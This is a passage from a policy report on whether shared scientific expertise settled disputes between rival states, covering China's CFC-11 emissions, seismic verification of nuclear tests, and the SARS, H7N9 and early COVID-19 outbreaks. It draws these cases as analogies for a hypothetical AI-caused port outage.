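China stayed out of the treaty in 1987, objecting mainly to the cost. It used few CFCs per person but expected to supply hundreds of millions of households with refrigerators, and rich countries had caused most of the damage.

In 1990 the parties set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. They promised about $160 million for the first three years, and about $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. Developing countries already had ten more years to comply than rich ones, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. China joined in 1991.

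The tobacco industry used CFC-11, the chemical at the centre of the later dispute, to puff up shredded leaf. A document on the Chinese phase-out from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, shows that each year's payment depended on meeting the previous year's targets. *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes a Chinese vice-minister's claim that the country had achieved half of the total reduction by developing countries. Experts had established why China's participation mattered, but it took a financial bargain to obtain it.

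### The gas that came back

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or 25 percent. The world should have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010. Old insulating foam would still leak it for decades, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year as those stocks ran down.

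Most of the team worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and they traced the source by elimination. A change in the winds could have slowed the decline, but other long-lived gases showed no change as large. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a northern source. In autumn samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, which it had not done before 2013. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase in emissions, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. That left unreported new production, although the team conceded that atmospheric changes might account for up to half of the estimated increase.

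Mauna Loa was too far away to locate the source. Scientists had put most early stations in remote places to measure clean background air. A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which catch pollution plumes from the mainland. They compared spikes in CFC-11 with weather records and calculated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the spikes. Caixin's *In Depth* (2019), a report by the Chinese business magazine, says eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. That increase was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of China's increase came from Shandong and Hebei.

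Four groups did the calculation with four different models, and their results agreed. Because they all used data from the same stations, this agreement was a check on the modelling but not on the measurements. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, provided more independent support by contacting 25 Chinese suppliers and makers of foam. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, and some said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

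### What Beijing said and did

The EIA gave the Chinese government its first list of companies within about a month of the 2018 paper. That July, inspectors demolished two underground factories. According to China's own account, in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), one was behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and had 145 tonnes of raw material, and the other was in an idle plant in Henan and had 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11. Inspectors then visited 1,172 companies across the country and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000.

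China had financial reasons to respond. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that the treaty's members brought the Multilateral Fund into their review of the illegal production, which raised the possibility of financial penalties or further help.

When Rigby's team named the two provinces in May 2019, the environment ministry rejected the finding. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) quotes a ministry centre's argument that legal foaming agents accounted for all the foam China had produced. The same statement welcomed long-term monitoring by foreign scientists. Two months earlier, the ministry had invited the researchers to a seminar in China.

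Chinese specialists also raised doubts. Yao Bo, of the national meteorological administration, respected the foreign teams but told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly 50 percent, which was close to the uncertainty Rigby's team had published. Rigby accepted that uncertainty but replied that an increase below the published range would be very difficult to reconcile with the changes measured in the air.

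Hu Jianxin of Peking University asked where so much CFC-11 could have gone. Caixin's calculation assumes that ten tonnes of use release one tonne into the air, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require 70,000 tonnes of use. China's whole quota for the legal alternative was only slightly above 60,000 tonnes. But Hu's objection depends on that ratio. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that production might have been only two to four times the extra emissions, because much of the gas escapes while workers are making the foam. At that ratio, China would have needed to produce 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes, which is much easier to hide than 70,000.

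The ministry tightened control, whatever it said in public. In June 2019 it sent teams to all 16 plants whose by-products included carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. It ordered the plants to install online monitors, gave provincial inspectors portable detectors, and began planning its own atmospheric monitoring network.

### How much did the finding achieve?

Emissions had already dropped by the end of that year. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

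| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global fall (range 30 to 90 percent). Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017 probably caused the fall. The pandemic cannot explain it, because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the first lockdowns.

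Some producers may have stopped making CFC-11 before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China began to drop one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* mentions a ministry document from January 2018 that already stressed strict controls on such chemicals. Montzka had described the slowdown at two scientific conferences in 2016, so Chinese officials could have heard of it early, but there is no evidence that they had.

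Inspectors also found far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied. The large producers had either closed or hidden their operations well. Staff at a factory in Hebei told the EIA that they received warnings of inspections and hid their materials.

The finding prompted the nationwide campaign against CFC-11, since the ministry presented the campaign as part of its response. It probably also kept production from recovering, because every producer now knew that foreign stations would detect a new plume. It does not account for the whole fall. The episode also shows that a government can act on a finding without accepting it.

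### Why an AI crisis would be harder

Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty. In the CFC-11 case, scientists took about five years to publish the rise in emissions and another year to name the provinces it came from. Beijing could use that time to dispute the numbers in public while it closed factories, and nobody was waiting to retaliate. After the port outage, Beijing's leaders would have only hours, and a finding with an error of 40 percent either way would not settle much.

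Foreign scientists also had independent evidence, which Beijing would largely lack after the port outage, but their air samples narrowed the source only to a province. It took campaigners' telephone calls and Chinese police raids to find the factories, so the last step of attribution needed help from the government under suspicion. Independent evidence also requires continued monitoring. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

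The 1987 negotiators had to win over only a few large chemical companies, and DuPont's change of mind altered the choices of the rest. The illegal trade was harder to stop because a workshop behind a seafood plant could supply it. AI resembles both cases. A few companies build the most capable models, and the two governments know which ones they are, but any customer of the American company could have launched the agents that disabled the port.

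## What did seismologists settle between nuclear rivals, and what could they not settle?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect it. Since 1958 governments have asked seismologists whether tremors inside a rival's borders were natural or came from secret weapons tests. As after the port outage, a government wants to know what its rival has done, sometimes within days, whereas the ozone negotiators mostly wanted to know what a chemical was doing to the atmosphere.

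### The Geneva experts of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had turned many people against testing. Washington wanted a reliable way to detect cheating before it signed a ban, while Moscow wanted the ban first. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out a detection system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political question, but agreed to the proposal in May.

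Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that the two governments still disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. The Soviet side saw it as a formality on the way to a treaty, and the American side as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Moscow put a senior diplomat in its delegation, while Washington sent physicists. The historian Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the physicists included one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. The American Secretary of State said he did not expect the physicists to need political guidance.

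The delegates met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They had little trouble with explosions in the air or the sea, but a deeply buried bomb gives off only seismic waves. They had only one accepted test for telling such a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations first moves down. The Western experts pointed out that anyone could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

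The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT). William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He thought this system would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed to recommend it. They disagreed about what to do with the other 10 percent. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious event, and the Soviet side wanted a veto over each visit.

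This agreement rested on measurements of a single underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada called Rainier. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a test ban, first announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. Rainier's signal on that record is one of many wiggles of about the same size within 24 hours.

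### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the chairman of the American experts told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The explosions had produced weaker signals than expected, and weaker signals are harder to pick out because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. In January 1959 the American negotiator therefore told his Soviet counterpart that Penney's network would work down to about 20 kilotons, not five.

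A second setback came when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would press on the walls without permanently deforming the rock, which could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Seismologists call this decoupling. Hans Bethe, a physicist who helped present the theory to the Soviet experts, recalled that they "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". The theory implied that Washington thought Moscow capable of cheating on a massive scale.

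The experts met again in November and December 1959, and Barth has reconstructed their arguments from the transcripts. The Soviet scientists dismissed the new data because the American seismograph did not match the 1958 specification. No scientist broke with their own side over the instrument. The Soviet side also wanted to leave out readings taken at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The Americans called this a statistical trick. For the largest explosion, the Soviet experts calculated an average magnitude of 5.1, and the Americans 4.8.

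These small differences greatly changed how many earthquakes a monitoring network would have to distinguish from an explosion. The American formula gave a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.65, which meant distinguishing it from 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviet formula gave it 4.2, which reduced the number to 3,000.

A later formula for the Nevada site, which Richards and Zavales quote, gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' figures. The comparison is rough because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, but it suggests that each side erred by about the same amount, in the direction that suited its government. Carl Romney, a leading American seismologist, had also told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.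 By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was about zero.

The scientists on both sides may have been sincere. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to disagree. Bethe supported a test ban and Latter opposed one, yet both defended the decoupling theory. Nationality predicted a scientist's position. The experts shared a discipline, but they had not agreed in advance which stations to count or how to treat outlying readings. They therefore lacked the common tests of validity that Haas requires of an epistemic community, and each choice about the data came up only when everyone could see which side it would help.

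Governments had also asked the experts a question that seismology could not answer. In early 1958 an American panel under Bethe had judged both how small an explosion a network could detect and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Richards and Zavales regard the second judgment as political, and point out that the panel had no diplomats or political scientists. Thirty years later the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, made the same distinction. Seismologists can estimate the chance of missing a small test, but how much a missed test matters depends on what a government thinks of the treaty and of its rival.

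In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, although the leaders of all three countries apparently wanted one. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission did not want one, so better science might not have been enough. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

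The dispute led Washington to fund the research that could have settled it. After an American panel recommended a major programme, Washington raised its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold and paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

### Did Moscow break the 150-kiloton limit?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the treaty allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Van der Vink and Paine say people called this the "whoops" clause. The United States did not ratify the treaty but said it would respect the limit. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

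The best evidence was seismic, and it depended on a formula for converting magnitude into yield:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield. American analysts knew the yields of American tests and a few French ones, so they had calibrated the formula largely on tests in Nevada.

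Nevada is a poor guide to Kazakhstan, where the main Soviet test site was. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and it transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales give formulas that other researchers published for the two sites, in 1981 and 1992:

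- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

If the Soviet Union tested a 100-kiloton weapon, well within the limit, the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2, or 5.95, because the logarithm of 100 is 2. An analyst using the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 from 5.95 and divide by 0.81. The result is a logarithm of about 2.51, or a yield of about 320 kilotons, which is more than twice the limit.

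| True yield in Kazakhstan | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 44 kilotons | 5.68 | 150 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | about 320 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | about 465 kilotons |

With these constants, any Soviet test above 44 kilotons would look like a violation. The actual error was smaller, because American analysts subtracted a correction for the difference in geology. The dispute was over its size. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times in a decade.

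The difference in geology could also have limited Moscow to smaller tests than Washington. In 1960 Washington proposed to permit underground tests below magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet negotiators accepted that threshold but not the American terms for inspection. By the later formulas, the threshold would have allowed tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

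Correcting for geology removes a systematic error that shifts every estimate in the same direction, but random errors remain. The usual claim in the 1980s was that estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would almost always be estimated at between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be too high. The agency concluded in 1988 that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

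Some American government scientists had suspected this much earlier. Sykes (1997) recalls in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that two seismologists at the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors foreign tests, found soon after 1974 that the official formula overestimated yields. Their own agency opposed them. Sykes then sat on a panel that reviewed the question, and after a majority agreed that the formula was wrong, nobody asked the panel to meet again. Sykes was a party to the dispute and supported a full test ban. Two of his colleagues at Columbia University, Richards and Kim (1997), also say in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that the government took more than ten years to change its procedures after the research pointed to the error.

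The two governments also disagreed about how to measure future yields. As the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* explains, Moscow thought distant seismometers were good enough, while Washington insisted on placing a cable in a shaft next to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and analysts calculate the yield from how fast it does so. Eventually each country let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range. Analysts then had a known yield at each site and could use it to correct the formula instead of arguing about the geology. The treaty came into force in 1990.

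### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists had reached the Soviet test site before the official measuring teams did. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that Moscow would let foreigners install seismometers around the site. On 28 May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement for three stations with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, according to a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko. That July the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Americans had set up the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, with about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan. The NRDC planned a computer network linking the stations with Moscow, Washington and a laboratory in San Diego.

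In 1987 American and Soviet scientists fired three large chemical explosions to test how well the stations' instruments picked them up. One record in the Office of Technology Assessment's report clearly shows a 0.01-kiloton explosion from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time. The agency expected the data to improve the correction for geology. But experts could not agree on how far results from one region would hold for the rest of the Soviet Union, so they could not settle from these data how small a test a nationwide network could detect.

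Their political effect is harder to measure. In 1963 Moscow had refused to accept as many annual inspections as Washington wanted, and now it was allowing American instruments close to its main test site. *The paradox of state strength* (2009), a study of Soviet security policy, credits a transnational community of disarmament advocates with considerable influence on Soviet decisions about nuclear testing in the 1980s. However, von Hippel (2013) explains that Velikhov belonged to Mikhail Gorbachev's circle of advisers, who already wanted to end the arms race. The scientists did more to help Gorbachev show that he would accept verification than to persuade him to want it. They had much less effect on the Reagan administration, which accused Moscow of likely violations the year after the stations opened.

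### A network before a treaty

Meanwhile, seismologists prepared for a complete test ban that governments had not yet agreed on. The Group of Scientific Experts, which worked under the UN's disarmament committee in Geneva, organized three trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. The third began on 1 January 1995, according to Sykes, while diplomats were still negotiating. When states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, a network was already sending data to a prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia.

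The treaty specifies 50 primary seismic stations, which transmit data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which computers query after detecting a possible event. By late 1997, 40 primary and 81 auxiliary stations were operating. Computers at the centre estimated the place, time and size of each event within hours, and analysts published a corrected list about two days later.

The centre does not say whether an event was an explosion. The United States and several other countries insisted on this during the negotiations, so each government draws its own conclusion from the common data. This avoids the worst of the 1959 quarrel, since nobody can dismiss the records as coming from a rival's instruments. It also leaves the hardest judgment to national agencies, which have other information and concerns.

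### The Kara Sea alarm of 1997

The network soon faced a real test. Shortly after 2 a.m. GMT on Saturday 16 August 1997, something shook the seabed near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its remaining nuclear test site. The region's most useful seismic array, in northern Norway, was down for repairs, but stations in Russia, Norway, Sweden and Finland detected the event. Within about an hour, the computers in Arlington had placed it more than 60 miles offshore.

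*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that American intelligence was already watching the test site before the tremor. Satellites had photographed technicians lowering equipment into the ground and running cables to nearby buildings, as they had before past tests, and Russia's minister of atomic energy had recently visited. Two days before the tremor, the US Air Force sent an aircraft to sample the air downwind, but it found no trace of a nuclear explosion.

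On Monday 18 August the Air Force told the CIA about the tremor, and about ten specialists from different agencies held an emergency meeting. They threw out the Russian and Swedish readings because they considered those instruments poorly calibrated, and concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert sent to senior officials left out this doubt and placed the event at the test site. It also mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old Soviet explosion. Intelligence officials could not explain the error.

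By Wednesday the White House had convened a meeting, and the State Department then summoned the Russian ambassador. On Thursday 21 August Frode Ringdal, who directed the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, sent the Pentagon a long fax placing the event at sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. According to Ringdal (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, his centre and a Russian one on the Kola Peninsula had each analysed the records and reached very similar results. Five days after the event, the Pentagon had a technical judgment shared by experts from a NATO country and from Russia, the accused country.

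It did not stop the accusation. On 28 August the *Washington Times* reported that American officials suspected a Russian test. The US government confirmed it was examining an event with "explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister called the event "an ordinary earthquake", the Arms Control Association reported.

More evidence emerged in September. The Air Force's own analysts placed the event 130 kilometres from the test site, the CIA's committee withdrew its claim that the tremor was linked to activity there, and British scientists pointed out that it resembled a 1986 earthquake nearby. The Norwegians found a smaller tremor from the same spot about four hours after the first. Earthquakes often have such aftershocks, while a small nuclear explosion there would not produce a detectable one. Then the Pentagon cancelled a talk at which the head of the Arlington centre was to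 present its analysis. As late as 17 October, a White House official said the event was "more likely than not explosive".

On 4 November the CIA (1997) published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the event was almost certainly not nuclear and had nothing to do with the work at the test site. The panel would not say whether the event was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. The US government had taken more than eleven weeks to drop its accusation, although a computer had found the right area in an hour.

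The seismologists did not fully agree about the 1997 event. Richards and Kim were sure it was an earthquake, partly because of the aftershock and partly because of the balance between two kinds of wave. Explosions mainly squeeze the surrounding rock, which produces strong compressional (P) waves, while earthquakes shear it, which makes the shear (S) waves relatively stronger. The balance recorded at a station in Finland looked more like that of an earthquake. Ringdal's team called this measure inconclusive and said the data did not allow a firm verdict, although they saw no sign of an explosion and thought the location pointed to an earthquake.

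The seismologists could dismiss the accusation once they agreed on the location, before they agreed on what the event was. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, so a nuclear test would have needed an elaborate drilling operation, and American intelligence found no trace of one.

Several things may explain why this took Washington so long. Sykes thinks officials who opposed the treaty leaked old information to discredit it shortly before President Clinton sent it to the Senate. He documents that the Pentagon had Ringdal's fax a week before the newspaper story, but not what the officials intended. Smith's sources mention distrust of Russia and reluctance to admit a mistake. The satellite pictures had also led the analysts to strongly expect a test before the ground shook. The pictures were accurate, but the weapons experiments Russia had been carrying out at the site were of a kind that produces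 no nuclear chain reaction and that the treaty allows.

### How arms control reached China

Experts can also affect rivals through ideas that take years to spread. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to a group of American strategists and scientists. Their theories of how nuclear war might start shaped the US negotiating position, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. The group was national, unlike the networks that most interested Haas, and its several factions agreed mainly in opposing common rivals. It influenced the Soviet government after it had persuaded its own.

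A government can take up such ideas without believing them. Chinese officials became much more active in arms control during the 1980s and 1990s. In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether they had changed their minds about what made China secure, which he called learning, or were pursuing the same aims by new methods, which he called adaptation. He concluded that adaptation explained most of the change.

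China's conduct on nuclear testing could mean that its government came to see a test ban as good for its security, or that it wanted to avoid blame. Chinese physicists had come to know their American counterparts through international meetings, and for a time the two countries' weapons laboratories were in contact. China signed the test ban in 1996 and has acknowledged no test since, but it has not ratified the treaty. The difference between the two motives would show if Beijing had a strong reason to test again and thought it could do so unnoticed.

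### The allegation about June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, alleged that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to New Kerala's *US Accuses China of 2020 Nuclear Test, Vows to Resume Own Testing*, he said China had used decoupling to make its tests harder to detect. China denied the allegation and urged Washington to recommit to the moratorium on testing.

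Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details on 17 February. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he located at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. *Mysterious 2020 explosion in China had hallmarks of nuclear test* (Hagstrom, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion.

The station belongs to the test-ban treaty's network, and the organization that runs the network was more cautious. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said the stations had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test on the day in question. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) added that they had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. Floyd said the seismic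 data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

His two statements are consistent, because detecting an event takes a weaker signal than identifying it. The Kara Sea event had a magnitude of about 3.5, and specialists with records from several countries still disagreed about how confidently they could identify it as an earthquake. An event of magnitude 2.75 produces waves less than a fifth as large.

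The location does not settle the matter either. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that the published coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also about 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion at Lop Nur. But location estimates for such faint events can be rough, and the coordinates are on land, where there is no deep water to make a test implausible. Natural earthquakes are also more common in the area than around Novaya Zemlya. A larger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck about 200 kilometres from the test site later the same day, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Satellite pictures of the site neither supported nor disproved the American claim.

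Decoupling makes the allegation especially hard to refute. Richards and Kim estimated that a magnitude of 3 near the Russian site could mean an ordinary explosion of about 50 tonnes, or one of a few thousand tonnes in a cavity large enough to muffle it fully. If Lop Nur is similar, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean roughly half those yields. Without evidence of a cavity, seismologists cannot tell from the signal which figure applies. Fully muffling a few thousand tonnes would take a cavity of more than 100,000 cubic metres, and Sykes doubts that anyone could build one that size in hard rock without radioactive gas leaking out.

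The treaty allows inspections of suspicious sites only after it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. In 1997 Sykes proposed that, without waiting for ratification, the two countries and Russia install seismic stations near one another's test sites and set off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons with foreign observers present. Such a test at Lop Nur would give analysts a known small explosion to compare with the signals of June 2020.

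## Did shared expertise keep pace with fast outbreaks?

When a new disease appears, the first patients are in one country's hospitals. Until a traveller carries the infection abroad, foreign experts depend on what that country's doctors and officials choose to tell them, whereas seismologists and atmospheric chemists can study a rival's territory from outside its borders. Governments also have only days or weeks before the disease spreads too far to contain. In both respects, outbreaks resemble the port outage more closely than ozone depletion or nuclear testing did.

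Chinese and foreign experts have faced three fast outbreaks since 2002. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and COVID-19 are caused by coronaviruses, and H7N9 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people. During the H7N9 and COVID-19 outbreaks, the main contacts between the United States and China were their disease-control agencies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC).

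| | SARS | H7N9 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | November 2002 | February 2013 | 27 December 2019 |
| First exchange between experts across borders | March 2003 | 31 March 2013 | 3 January 2020 |
| Shared judgment | 10 April 2003: a new coronavirus | 31 March: a bird flu new to humans. Late April: no sustained spread between people | 11 January: the genome. 20 January: it spreads between people |
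| Government action | 20 April 2003: Beijing admits the scale | Early April 2013: Shanghai closes live-poultry markets | 23 January: Wuhan locks down. 31 January: Washington restricts entry |

### SARS, 2002–2003

The first SARS cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. China's government waited more than two months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) or its own people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. By March 2003 the infection had reached Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. *A novel coronavirus associated with severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) links the worldwide outbreak to exposures that began with one sick health worker from Guangdong.

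Carlo Urbani, a WHO scientist, reported cases of SARS from a hospital in Hanoi and later died of the disease. WHO issued a global alert in mid-March and then, according to *Molecular mechanisms of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)*, had eleven laboratories in nine countries work together to find the cause. On 10 April researchers published evidence that it was a new coronavirus. They had tested samples from patients in seven countries by growing the virus, looking for it under electron microscopes, and searching for its genetic material and for antibodies. Because the methods and patients differed, the results were largely independent checks on one another.

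Beijing's secrecy had delayed the search by months, but it could do little to slow the laboratories once they had patients outside mainland China. The laboratories' finding did not end the secrecy. On 20 April, Beijing dismissed the health minister and the capital's mayor and admitted to many more cases than before. In the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), Yanzhong Huang blames most of China's early resistance to outside help on how its central government was organized and run. He writes that the government changed course after heavy pressure from inside and outside the country. SARS infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774.

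Some scientists worked together during the 2003 SARS outbreak. *Real-Time Polymerase Chain Reaction for Detecting SARS Coronavirus, Beijing, 2003* (Zhai, Briese and colleagues, 2004) describes a test that researchers in Beijing and at Columbia University developed and used on more than 700 samples. US CDC also opened an office in Beijing in 2003. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* records that the Chinese health ministry informed WHO of a new case in Guangzhou on 26 December that year. Four laboratories worked together to confirm that case and three more.

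### H7N9, 2013

On 29 March 2013 China CDC confirmed that three people had caught H7N9, which nobody had previously found in humans. All three died. China told WHO two days later, according to *Emergence of Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Causing Severe Human Illness* (2013).

Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequences immediately through GISAID, a database for sharing influenza data. *GISAID*, a short history of the database, calls this unprecedented. A laboratory with the sequence can design a test or start developing a vaccine without waiting for a sample. Researchers had candidate vaccine viruses within a few weeks. China's national influenza centre also sent the virus itself to qualified laboratories around the world.

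The two countries exchanged people as well as data. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* reports that two US CDC epidemiologists went to China to analyse surveillance data and design studies, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months in Atlanta learning a sequencing method. Less than three weeks after China's report to WHO, a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts, including Americans, visited Beijing and Shanghai from 18 to 24 April.

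The urgent question was whether the virus was passing between people. Staff of both agencies looked for it in 20,739 samples from people with flu-like illness in the affected provinces (Xu, Havers and colleagues, 2013, *Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China*). Only six samples contained it, whereas many would have if H7N9 had been spreading widely and causing mostly mild illness. By 28 April doctors had confirmed 125 cases, mostly in people who had been near live poultry.

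This was an easier test of cooperation than SARS, because the experts had mostly reassuring news. Closing poultry markets hurt traders, but nobody had to quarantine a city. Ties with American scientists were also just one of several things that had changed since 2003. The revised International Health Regulations required governments to notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and China had invested heavily in disease control.

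### COVID-19, December 2019 to February 2020

On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reported that three members of one family had the same unexplained pneumonia. She thought this unlikely unless the disease was infectious. The same day, a commercial laboratory told another Wuhan hospital that it had found a new coronavirus.

Foreign experts first heard of the outbreak through a leak. On 30 December somebody put two internal notices from Wuhan's health commission online. A Chinese news site confirmed they were genuine, and a user of ProMED, a US-based mailing list about outbreaks, posted a machine translation of the site's story. WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak from that post on 31 December and asked its office in China to seek official verification.

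Robert Redfield, the director of the US CDC, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, George Gao, on 3 January, then called the US health secretary, Alex Azar. The next day Redfield offered to send laboratory and outbreak specialists, and on 6 January he and Azar repeated the offer in an official letter. Neither government disclosed what Gao replied, if anything, and no US CDC team went.

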